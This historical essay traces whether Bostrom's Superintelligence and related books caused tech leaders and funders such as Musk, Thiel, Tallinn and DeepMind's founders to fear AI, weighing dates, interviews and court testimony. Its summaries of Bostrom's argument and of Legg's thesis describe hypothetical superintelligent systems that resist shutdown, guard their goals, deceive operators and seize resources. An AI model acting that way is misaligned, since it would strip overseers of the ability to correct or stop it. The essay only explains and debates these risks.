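# How superintelligence books moved tech leaders and philanthropists, 2014–2017

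## The books, the argument and the timeline

On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX and chief executive of Tesla, wrote on Twitter that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that artificial intelligence (AI) was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The post alone does not show whether the book caused his fear of AI or matched one he already had.

Between 2014 and 2017, Musk and several other rich or famous people in technology and science said that superintelligence, a machine intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, could be a grave danger. The physicist Stephen Hawking said so in December 2014, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, in January 2015. Some of them thought it posed an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Musk gave $10 million for safety research, and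 he and the investor Sam Altman backed a new laboratory, OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, made the risk one of its priorities.

### Three books

James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, published *Our Final Invention*, a work of journalism, on 1 October 2013. Barrat argues that a self-improving system with goals will protect itself and gather resources, whatever its makers built it to do, unless they give it meticulous instructions not to. Scientific American's reviewer doubted that AI would change the world as radically as Barrat expects, but still thought a major AI event much more likely than a major asteroid impact. The reviewer also found the book weak on solutions.

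*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a work of philosophy by Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Oxford University Press published it in Britain on 3 July 2014, and the American edition came out at the start of September. Musk recommended the book before most Americans could buy it, as ABC News noted in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). It sold well for a university-press title, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described it as a dense meditation that had become a *New York Times* best-seller.

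Specialists respected the book for its rigour. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) observed that earlier writing on long-term AI risk had mostly consisted of conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books such as Barrat's. He judged Bostrom's by far the best work on the subject to date, but found its last chapters abstract, with few concrete suggestions for acting on the concerns raised earlier. A rich reader whom the book had convinced would still have needed someone else to explain whom to fund and for what.

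Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Life 3.0* on 23 August 2017. By then Musk had made his gift, OpenAI was more than a year old and Open Philanthropy had changed its priorities, so the book cannot have prompted any of these events.

### Bostrom's argument

The case in *Superintelligence* runs in five steps.

1. Machines may come to out-think humans. Bostrom gives no date. In a survey of AI experts that he helped to run, the median answer put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by mid-century, and he advised readers to spread their expectations over a wide range of years. Software has advantages that brains lack, because its owners can copy it, edit it and give it more memory.

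2. A lead may grow fast. Bostrom writes the speed at which a system's intelligence improves as a fraction: the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). At first the effort comes from human engineers. Past a crossover point most of it comes from the system itself, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. Unless the difficulty rises just as quickly, growth accelerates, and one project could pull so far ahead that nobody could stop it.

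3. Intelligence does not bring good goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and that skill can serve the counting of sand grains as well as the curing of disease. The thesis does not require him to deny that moral truths exist. A machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty makes such truths move a person to act.

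4. Most goals make resources and self-preservation useful. A machine that still exists next year can work towards its goal next year, which gives it a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Similar reasoning gives it cause to keep its goal unaltered, to become more intelligent, to improve its technology and to acquire more resources. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had set out the underlying idea in 2008.

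5. People must therefore solve the problem of control before they build the machine. A superintelligence with a harmful goal would foresee attempts to switch it off and guard against them, so its makers could not count on correcting a mistake afterwards. A large part of the task is what researchers now call the value alignment problem, that of making a powerful AI system pursue what people actually want.

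Bostrom's usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would do better without humans, who might switch it off and whose bodies contain atoms that it could turn into paperclips. Shortly after the book came out, Miles interviewed him for *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* and asked whether a modest target would help, such as 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom replied that the machine would then try to maximise the probability of having hit the target exactly. It would still have reason to get rid of humans, and it might build counting equipment the size of a planet, since each recount would slightly reduce its uncertainty. Miles also suggested the goal of making people happy. Bostrom answered that if happiness means pleasure, the machine might put electrodes into every human brain.

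Critics aimed mostly at the second step. Brundage reports three objections:

- The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to race ahead of the rest of the world.
- The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology reliably speeds up its progress, which weakens the assumed link between effort and results.
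- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, one that human intelligence may face too.

Brundage concluded that the book "hardly settles the issue". If the critics are right, the argument changes but does not fail, because steps three and four contain no claims about speed. A slower transition would also give people more time to notice and correct errors. Bostrom worried that in a slow transition, with many comparable systems competing, digital minds could multiply until wages fell below what a human needs to live on.

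The third step, the orthogonality thesis, covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but not which ones engineers are likely to build. To argue about likelihood, Bostrom adds the claim that a simple goal such as making paperclips is easier to program than a human-like set of values. Readers who expect engineers to be able to teach machines human values can therefore accept the thesis and still doubt his conclusion.

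Much of this was in print before 2014. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from 2003, contains the paperclip machine and a warning that AI might go from human level to superintelligence in days rather than years. The two theses about goals appeared in the 2012 paper. A person could therefore have learned Bostrom's argument, directly or second hand, years before reading his book.

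### Dates, 2012 to 2017

Most of the dates below come from *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2012 | Bostrom publishes *The Superintelligent Will* |
| Autumn 2012 | A deep learning program wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest |
| 1 October 2013 | Barrat publishes *Our Final Invention* |
| 26 January 2014 | Google announces that it has bought the AI company DeepMind |
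| 3 July 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain |
| 3 August 2014 | Musk recommends *Superintelligence* on Twitter |
| 2 December 2014 | Hawking tells the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race |
| 2–5 January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute (FLI) holds a conference on AI in Puerto Rico |
| 28 January 2015 | Gates states his concern about superintelligence on the website Reddit |
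| 1 July 2015 | FLI announces the first research grants from Musk's $10 million |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI's founders announce the new laboratory |
| March 2016 | DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| 6 May 2016 | Open Philanthropy explains why AI risk is a major priority for the year |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million |
| 23 August 2017 | Tegmark publishes *Life 3.0* |

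### Four possible causes and three tests

The concern could have reached these people in four ways. They could have read the books. They could have heard the argument in person, since Bostrom and a few others had been making it for more than a decade, sometimes to people with money or influence. They could have picked it up at conferences, which brought researchers and donors together. Or they could have begun to worry without reading or hearing any argument, by closely watching the results of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which has driven most progress in AI since 2012.

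The four influences are hard to separate. In August 2015, for instance, Musk and Bostrom both sat on a panel about AI risk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Anything Musk believed about AI risk after that could have come from Bostrom's book, from Bostrom himself or from the other panellists.

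An endorsement does little to separate them. The day's news coverage tended to read Musk's tweet as the effect of the book, and Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* put it outright: "Clearly, the book had a deep impact". But a man who already feared AI would also have been glad to recommend a learned book that agreed with him. In terms of probability, a piece of evidence shifts the odds between two explanations by a single ratio:

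odds after the tweet = odds before it × (chance of the tweet if the book frightened him ÷ chance of the tweet if he was already afraid)

If the two chances are about equal, the ratio is close to one and the tweet leaves the odds where they were.

The surrounding details do not change the ratio much either way. Musk followed the recommendation with a second message, which Pasick reproduced in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. He hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (a boot loader is a small program that starts a larger one), and added that this was "increasingly probable". The word "superintelligence" fits someone who had just read Bostrom, while "increasingly" sounds more like someone who had been watching a trend. Pasick mentions that Musk also endorsed Barrat's book, and according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*, he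 had earlier invested in an AI company called Vicarious. Both facts suggest that his interest went beyond one book.

Counting endorsements also overstates how often the book persuaded famous readers, because those who found it unconvincing had little reason to say so publicly. In an interview with Fitch in *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said that one of his aims had been to draw attention to the risk, and that this had now happened, including among some funders. He was saying that a change he had hoped for had occurred, which is a weaker claim than that his book caused it.

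Three questions do better than endorsements, put to each person in turn.

A remark, gift or investment motivated by worry about AI and dated before July 2014 shows that *Superintelligence* was not the origin of that worry, although the book may still have strengthened it. A lack of earlier remarks is much weaker evidence that the worry began with the book, because people worry in private, and some had already met the argument through Bostrom's papers, through Barrat or over dinner.

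A statement that names the book as the cause, such as "this book changed my mind", is the closest thing to direct evidence of what persuaded someone. Calling a book "worth reading" does not credit it with changing the person's mind. Even when people do name a book, memory is selective, and a title is easier to recall than a series of conversations. An account from the time deserves more weight than one given years later, after the book had become famous.

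Donations, new organisations and redirected grant budgets are better evidence of changed conduct than tweets, because they take money and time. Such changes are fairly easy to spot because the field was so small. Bostrom told Miles in August 2014 that "maybe six people" worked full time on controlling superintelligence, and said he hoped the book would encourage more. It is harder to say what caused the changes. The Puerto Rico conference took place after *Superintelligence* was published and before every large gift in the table, and AlphaGo had also beaten Lee Sedol by the time Open Philanthropy set out its priorities in May 2016.

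The questions are meant to uncover what difference the book made, compared with what would have happened without it. The case for a large effect is strongest where someone showed no earlier concern, credited the book at the time and then spent money or effort differently. If someone was concerned before the book came out, *Superintelligence* can at most have strengthened that concern or made it easier to act on and to express in public.

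## Funders and founders who worried before the books

Some funders of AI research and of work on its dangers had been discussing superintelligence for years before Bostrom's book came out. Several knew each other through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher with no academic credentials who published essays online. Yudkowsky, who also knew Peter Thiel, had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small Californian charity that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He expected AI to become enormously powerful and feared that it would destroy humanity.

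### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summits

Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal and was a partner in the venture capital firm Founders Fund. According to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, he also funded the Singularity Summit, an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted. The conference was named after the idea that smarter-than-human machines will one day change the world faster than anyone can foresee.

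At the 2009 summit, Thiel sat on a panel with Yudkowsky. The moderator, from the Singularity Institute, asked when each panellist had realised they wanted to change the world. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel answered that he had known from an early age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

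Thiel was therefore interested in superintelligence by 2009, at least five years before Bostrom's book. The evidence that he feared it is weaker, because people went to the summits out of hope as well as worry, and someone who wants to save the world with a technology may be more eager to speed it up than to guard against it.

### The founding of DeepMind

Shane Legg's fear is much better documented. Legg, a New Zealander who earned his doctorate in Switzerland, was one of DeepMind's three founders. *The Infinity Machine* (2026), by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, tells the company's history and draws on more than thirty hours of interviews with another founder, Demis Hassabis. Tianpan.co's chapter-by-chapter summary of the book (2026) describes how Legg came to his views.

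Legg's 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, built on AIXI, his supervisor Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of a perfectly intelligent agent. AIXI can learn any pattern that a computer could generate, and it uses what it has learned to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it because it would need infinite computing power, but theorists can use it to study what a machine would do if it were extremely good at pursuing a goal and had no other motives.

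Legg answered, in tianpan.co's paraphrase, that even without malice the machine would resist being switched off, deceive operators who tried to constrain it and gather far more resources than its task required. He gave this answer six years before *Superintelligence*, and it is close to the fourth and fifth steps of Bostrom's argument. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, Legg called AI his "number one risk for this century". His estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 5% to 50%.

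Legg got to know Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where Hassabis had just finished a doctorate in neuroscience. Mallaby told the writer Yascha Mounk that Legg and Hassabis had met at a lecture on safety. In 2010, Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do anything the brain can do.

Legg and Hassabis found their first large investor, Thiel, through the people who worried most about superintelligence. In Mallaby's account, as retold in Millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI race by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction, and sets the meeting at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. In tianpan.co's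 version, the party and the summit are a single event in August 2010. Thiel most likely gave the party for people attending the summit.

Hassabis expected to have about a minute with Thiel and had spent a year preparing for it. Having learned that Thiel loved chess, he talked about the bishop and the knight. Players give the two pieces the same value, but each can do things the other cannot, and Hassabis said that the tension between them made the game so rich. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day, according to Business Insider. He and his firm then invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) in DeepMind, and his partner Luke Nosek joined its board.

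A conference run by a man who feared AI helped to finance a company that set out to build it. The founders saw no contradiction. Metz and colleagues report that the founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world from AI's risks because they understood them. Suleyman said the goal was to mitigate the technology's downsides, not to stop it.

Thiel's later conduct suggests that he was mainly an investor with a taste for unusual ideas. When DeepMind tried to raise $65 million, his partners at Founders Fund decided not to lead the round because the company had no product, no revenue and no plan to get any. According to tianpan.co, the round closed at just over $25 million, of which Founders Fund supplied $9.2 million. Nobody in that account cites the danger of AI as a reason to invest or to hold back.

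Thiel eventually turned on Yudkowsky. In a September 2025 lecture, he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", the first being the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reported the remarks from recordings. His view in 2025 does not establish what he thought in 2009, but nothing he is known to have said or done in the earlier period shows much fear of AI either. He matters to this history because he funded the gatherings where other people met.

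DeepMind's founders acted on their concern when Google and Facebook tried to buy the company. They insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any general AI it built. Google accepted and announced the purchase in January 2014, six months before *Superintelligence* appeared. Facebook had offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions, according to Metz and colleagues. Giving up money for the conditions would be evidence of sincere worry, but Hassabis also had another reason to turn Facebook down. Over dinner, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had seemed no more excited by AI than by virtual reality or 3D printing. The ethics board met only once. The founders clearly wanted protection against misuse of their technology, but it is less clear how much they gave up to get it.

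### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and one of Skype's founding engineers, read Yudkowsky's free online essays around 2009, then met Yudkowsky and began giving money to the cause. He is perhaps the clearest case of a rich person whose concern about AI began with a text, but the essays were five years older than Bostrom's book.

Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. Replying to a forum post titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that he had taken no part in the first round, but that his investment fund had joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. He was also an investor director of DeepMind, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile page *Jaan Tallinn*. This gave him an inside view of the most ambitious AI laboratory of the time while he was paying for research into what might go wrong with AI.

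In 2012 Tallinn, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, proposed a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The Independent later credited Tallinn with providing the "seedcorn money". A forum post from the launch that November, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge*, noted that Google News listed 119 sources on the story. Much of the coverage was facetious, and The Register wrote of academics who feared the "RISE of the MACHINES". Still, newspaper readers could learn in 2012 that eminent people at Cambridge took the danger seriously.

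Tallinn was also one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), along with Max Tegmark, who later wrote *Life 3.0*. An encyclopedia entry, *Future of Life Institute*, dates the founding to March 2014, and at the end of May CSER reported that Tallinn had spoken at the launch the week before. FLI, which organised the Puerto Rico conference, therefore existed before Bostrom's book appeared.

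Tallinn is the clearest case of a wealthy person whose worry did not come from *Superintelligence*. He gave money and put his name and time into two new institutions before the book appeared in July 2014. Bostrom still had some influence on him, however. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had worked on the same problem for years, and a reader of either would have met ideas they shared.

### CSER's advisory board

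CSER recruited advisers who later became some of the best-known voices on AI risk, starting with Stephen Hawking. On 8 January 2013, VICE's *Stephen Hawking Versus the Robot Apocalypse* reported that he had joined the group, which was then still called the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk.

Tegmark and Stuart Russell were members by 6 May 2014, when the philosophy faculty at the University of Cambridge (2014) announced that they and Hawking, "all members of the Advisory Board", had joined the physicist Frank Wilczek in calling for more research on the possible risks of AI. Russell carried particular weight with computer scientists because he co-wrote the standard AI textbook. CSER welcomed him and the philosopher Peter Singer in an undated notice, *Advisory board additions*, which said that Russell would advise its researchers on safe ways to develop advanced AI.

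Bostrom also had a seat on the board. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), a news item of 5 August, calls Bostrom a "CSER board member" while reporting Musk's tweet about his book, but does not describe Musk as an adviser. By 1 September, the University of Auckland's blog post *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014) listed Musk alongside Hawking and Tegmark, and in October CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* reported that he had joined "several months ago". Musk therefore joined in mid-2014, possibly within weeks of reading Bostrom. CSER's notice welcoming him mentions that he had already spoken about the risks of advanced AI, so the board did not introduce him to the subject.

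Membership of an advisory board is modest evidence of belief, since it requires little more than permission to use a name. CSER also studied extreme climate change and dangerous biotechnology, and Hawking may have joined in 2013 because of those. His membership does show that he could have heard the argument about AI from colleagues he respected 18 months before *Superintelligence*. The joint call of May 2014 is stronger evidence, because it was entirely about AI and came out two months before the book.

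Edge, a website and discussion club for scientists and thinkers, held dinners for technology billionaires, but these belong to a later stage. Edge shows Bostrom at its 2015 "Billionaires' Dinner" with Salar Kamangar, a former chief executive of YouTube and an early member of Google's product team. Bostrom attended as the writer of *Superintelligence*, by then a best-seller. The dinner reflects the access the book helped give him, but it cannot explain why anyone was worried before 2014.

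### A book from inside the network

Bostrom wrote for a general audience, but he was a central member of this group. According to a reader's review on Goodreads, he thanks Hassabis in his acknowledgements. The Future of Humanity Institute, his own centre, advertised the book with praise from Russell, Rees and Tegmark. Rees had co-founded CSER, and Russell and Tegmark sat on its board, so all three had ties to Bostrom and the subject apart from the book.

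Their praise is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the book was changing minds. Suppose that praise from one eminent scientist doubles the odds that it was. If three scientists had come to the book separately, their praise would multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But if the three had already discussed the danger and agreed about it, the second and third would probably have praised the book whether or not it had changed anyone's mind. Their praise would then barely change the odds, and the total factor would be little more than 2. These numbers are invented, but praise from any group of famous admirers who knew one another should be discounted in the same way.

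The credit does not divide neatly between the book and the personal contacts. The group discussed ideas from Bostrom's papers, and it gave his book critics, famous supporters and some of its first readers. Legg's thesis, Tallinn's donations, CSER, FLI and the conditions that DeepMind's founders set for Google all came before the book, so they would have happened anyway. It is harder to say whether the group would have reached many people beyond itself without the book.

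One answer is that the concern needed the book to be taken seriously. Doof Media's *Superintelligence Manufacturing Credibility* (2015) made this case bluntly. For about a decade the leading voice on AI safety had been Yudkowsky, whom critics could dismiss as a high-school dropout who wrote Harry Potter fan fiction. Then an Oxford professor raised the same concern. On this view the book's contribution was respectability, which would explain how it could matter so much despite containing few ideas new to insiders.

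The dates support only part of this account. Rees and Price had already given the concern Cambridge's prestige in 2012, and the press had noticed. Doof Media also counts Hawking and Russell among those *Superintelligence* influenced, but both had publicly called for research on AI risk before it was published. Russell may have read the manuscript by then, since he supplied a quotation for the book, but he was also already advising CSER on the subject.

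The book could make more difference to people who had never been to a Singularity Summit and knew no one like Tallinn or Yudkowsky. For them it could have been the first careful version of the argument they met. Even so, some of them heard of the book from insiders. Musk, whose tweet sent many people to it, had invested in DeepMind after talking with Hassabis about the danger of superintelligent machines, and was a shareholder until Google bought the company.

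## How Elon Musk came to fear AI

The published accounts of Musk's 2012 conversation with Hassabis are all recollections from at least five years later, and they disagree about whether Musk feared AI before it. His public statements about AI are firmer evidence, but the earliest known one dates from April 2014.

### The conversation at SpaceX

Musk and Hassabis met in 2012 at a conference run by Thiel's investment fund. When Hassabis later visited the SpaceX rocket factory, Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines could become superintelligent and might decide to dispose of people. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, then decided that Hassabis might be right. He invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way of monitoring it. *Inside Elon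 Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), adapted from Isaacson's biography of Musk, tells this story partly through Hassabis.

Metz and colleagues give much the same account. They write that Hassabis said the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists, and that Musk, who had not thought of that danger, was speechless.

Vanity Fair had printed a different version in March 2017, and Taylor reprinted its opening in *Elon Musk Takes On AI*. In it, Hassabis tells Musk that he is working on the most important project in the world, artificial superintelligence. Musk replies that this is one reason to colonise Mars, so that people have a "bolt-hole" if AI turns on them. Hassabis, amused, says AI would follow them.

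In the 2023 versions, Hassabis gave Musk his fear of AI, while in the 2017 version Musk was already afraid and Hassabis convinced him that his escape plan would fail. The 2017 version is closer to the event, but Musk was by then famous for warning about AI, and the story suited that reputation. Two other recollections fit the 2017 version slightly better. According to a dated list of Musk's statements on the website Emerj, he told an audience at Stanford in October 2015 that in college he had picked out AI as one of five things that would most affect humanity, and he called it double-edged. Musk (2024), in his *Complaint* against OpenAI, said that he became "increasingly concerned" after talking with Hassabis, which allows for some earlier concern. Hassabis probably took an idea Musk already had and made it more specific and urgent.

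In every version of the story, a founder of DeepMind raised the subject with Musk two years before *Superintelligence* came out. Hassabis ran DeepMind with Legg, and both men knew Yudkowsky. Some of what Musk heard in the canteen probably came from that circle, and perhaps from Bostrom's papers, but it reached him by word of mouth.

Musk's investment in DeepMind is better documented than the conversation, because he explained it on television in June 2014. Metz and colleagues report that he broke his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run to make it.

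### The fight over DeepMind

A few weeks after the SpaceX visit, according to Isaacson, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and its chief executive at the time. The two had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto. Musk brought up the dangers of AI almost obsessively in their late-night conversations, and Page dismissed them. Page became interested in DeepMind after he saw its software playing old Atari video games.

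At the end of 2013, Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, the partner of Thiel's who had joined DeepMind's board, tried to raise the money to buy it themselves. At a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis, trying to talk him out of the sale. Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Metz and colleagues put the price at $650 million.

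The details of the call come from Isaacson's 2023 account and from Musk's complaint, which follows it closely. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, The Spectator's review of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, gives the bid some separate support by listing Musk among the bidders, alongside Zuckerberg and Google's founders.

Musk tried to buy DeepMind at least six months before Bostrom's book appeared, but the attempt is weaker evidence that he feared AI than it looks. He talked to Hassabis about who would control AI, and a rival who simply wanted DeepMind for himself might have said the same. In the complaint, Musk gave both fear and competition as motives. He wrote that AI in the hands of a closed, profit-making company endangered humanity, and that a Google with human-level AI would be nearly impossible to compete with.

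Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member, which was the ethics board that DeepMind's founders had asked for. It met only once, on 14 August 2015, at SpaceX. Musk decided that the council was a sham. According to Isaacson, Musk began holding dinners to discuss how to counter Google and make AI safer.

### What Musk said in 2014

The earliest recording Emerj found of Musk voicing fears about AI is from 12 April 2014, in a playful conversation with the investor Steve Jurvetson. Jurvetson mentioned that SpaceX had named its data centre Cyberdyne Systems, after the company that builds the killer machines in the *Terminator* films.

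On 17 June, the business channel CNBC asked Musk why he had invested in the AI company Vicarious. He said he had put money into Vicarious and DeepMind without looking for a return, because he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence". He saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there", but supported this only with references to *Terminator* and a Monty Python joke about nobody expecting the Spanish Inquisition. When the presenters asked what could be done, he said he did not know.

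This interview is the best evidence that *Superintelligence* did not start Musk's worry about AI. It took place 16 days before the book went on sale in Britain. Musk was speaking on the record about money he had already spent, and he had no lawsuit that might have influenced his account.

Readers of LessWrong discussed the interview in a thread called *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*. One hoped that a report from MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, might "magically" reach Musk's desk, and another doubted him because he had cited *Terminator*. Although Musk knew Thiel, Nosek and Hassabis, these readers evidently did not see him as part of their community.

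Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on 3 August, a month after it came out in Britain, so he could have bought the British edition. He might have received an advance copy through someone like Bostrom or Rees, since he joined CSER's advisory board at about this time, but there is no known evidence that he did. His remarks in June contain none of Bostrom's terms or examples, which is slight evidence that he had not read the book by then.

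Musk recommended Barrat's book, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* noted that October. In early 2015 he also twice recommended a long, funny article about superintelligence on the blog Wait But Why, calling it a "good primer" the first time. People recommend primers for the benefit of others, and Musk may have tweeted about Bostrom for the same reason.

By October he talked about AI differently. On the 6th, Isaacson interviewed him on stage at a Vanity Fair conference, and Musk described a machine engaged in "recursive self-improvement", in which each improvement makes it better at improving itself. He said the effect would be very bad if the machine's "utility function" (the score it tries to maximize) were harmful to humanity. His example was a program for getting rid of spam email, which might conclude that the best way to do so was to get rid of humans.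 Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, the program would destroy humanity in pursuit of a harmless goal.

Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, also reported that Musk did not expect Mars to be a good refuge, because the catastrophe would probably follow people there. Hassabis is supposed to have made this point to Musk in 2012, and Geier's article is the earliest trace of their conversation in a record from the time.

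Speaking at MIT on 24 October, Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", compared building it to "summoning the demon", and said he was increasingly inclined to favour national and perhaps international regulation. Emerj credited these remarks with his first big burst of press coverage on the subject; his August tweets had drawn much less attention.

### When Page called him a "specieist"

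*Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (pbokelly, 2017) quotes the 2017 Vanity Fair article, in which Musk was already talking about his "many conversations with Larry". One of his arguments with Larry Page has since become famous. At his birthday party in Napa Valley, Musk said that without safeguards, AI might replace humans or even make them extinct. Page asked why that would matter, since machines that surpassed humans would just be the next stage of evolution. He called Musk a "specieist", someone who favours his own species over digital life, and Musk replied that he was pro-human.

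Tegmark's *Life 3.0* supports Musk's account of Page's position. According to a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the book describes Page arguing passionately that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

Isaacson dates the party to 2013, but Metz and colleagues date it to July 2015. The date determines which events the insult could have caused.

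| Event | If Page said it in 2013 | If Page said it in July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk tries to stop Google buying DeepMind, end of 2013 | The insult could have been a motive | The insult came about 18 months too late |
| Musk warns the public about AI, 2014 | The insult could have been a motive | The insult came too late |
| Musk agrees to back a new AI laboratory, June 2015 | The insult could have been a motive, two years on | The insult came shortly afterwards |
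| Musk and Page stop speaking | The friendship survived the insult by about two years | The friendship ended within weeks |

The evidence for 2015 is stronger. Metz and colleagues specify Musk's 44th birthday, describe a three-day party at which guests gathered round to listen, and say that they interviewed two people who were there. Musk told them that the insult was "the last straw", and he and Page stopped speaking soon afterwards. A 2013 date is hard to reconcile with that break, because in 2014 Page was still saying in public that he would rather leave his money to Musk than to charity, as Thier (2023) recalled in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*. Musk also dated the argument to 2015 when he testified in court.

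Musk's 2024 complaint also dates the argument to 2013, but this is probably not independent evidence, because his lawyers seem to have taken the scene, including its date, from Isaacson. The complaint describes the argument in almost the same words as Isaacson does, and it puts quotation marks around a phrase that he had written as a paraphrase. It is also possible that Musk and Page had a similar argument in 2013, and that Isaacson placed the insult at the wrong party.

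Musk's worry about Page, unlike the insult, certainly began before July 2015. In *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*, an extract from his biography of Musk, Vance describes their first long dinner, when Musk said he was losing sleep over the thought that Page might be building AI-enhanced robots capable of destroying mankind. Musk thought Page well-intentioned but feared that he "could produce something evil by accident". The extract doesn't date the dinner, but Fortune (2015) announced the biography's publication that May. According to Vice's *The Odd Empathy of Elon Musk*, that dinner led to monthly ones, and the two men talked for about 40 hours in all. If every dinner lasted two and a half hours, as the first did, there were 16, and the first took place around the end of 2013 or the start of 2014. Even if each lasted four hours, the first took place by the middle of 2014.

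### The version he told in court

In April 2026 Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost the following month. He told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also testified that his concerns had crystallised in that 2015 meeting with Page.

None of Musk's public explanations from 2014 mention Page. He talked instead about how fast AI was improving and about machines that improve themselves in pursuit of bad goals. By the summer of 2015 he had called AI probably the biggest existential threat and given $10 million for safety research, so a conversation with Page that July cannot have formed his view. He did not quite say that it had, since he also told the jury that he had been "extremely concerned" for a long time, according to ABC7 News'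 *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). His testimony is best read as saying that Page's attitude drove him to set up a rival laboratory.

Even that claim is hard to reconcile with the dates. In his *First Amended Complaint* (2024), Musk quoted emails in which Altman suggested an AI project to him on 25 May 2015 and sent a detailed proposal on 24 June, which Musk said he agreed to. If the party took place in July, Musk had accepted the plan before Page insulted him, though the insult may have strengthened his resolve.

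Musk had reasons to tell the story this way. He was accusing Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, of betraying a non-profit meant to benefit humanity, and wanted more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. A founder moved by Page's indifference to human survival makes a sympathetic plaintiff, and turning the laboratory into a profit-making company looks like a worse betrayal if it was founded to counter a profit-making Google. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about beating Google in the AI race, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Savitt's clients had just as much to gain from that version, and they pointed out that Musk's own company, xAI, competes with OpenAI.

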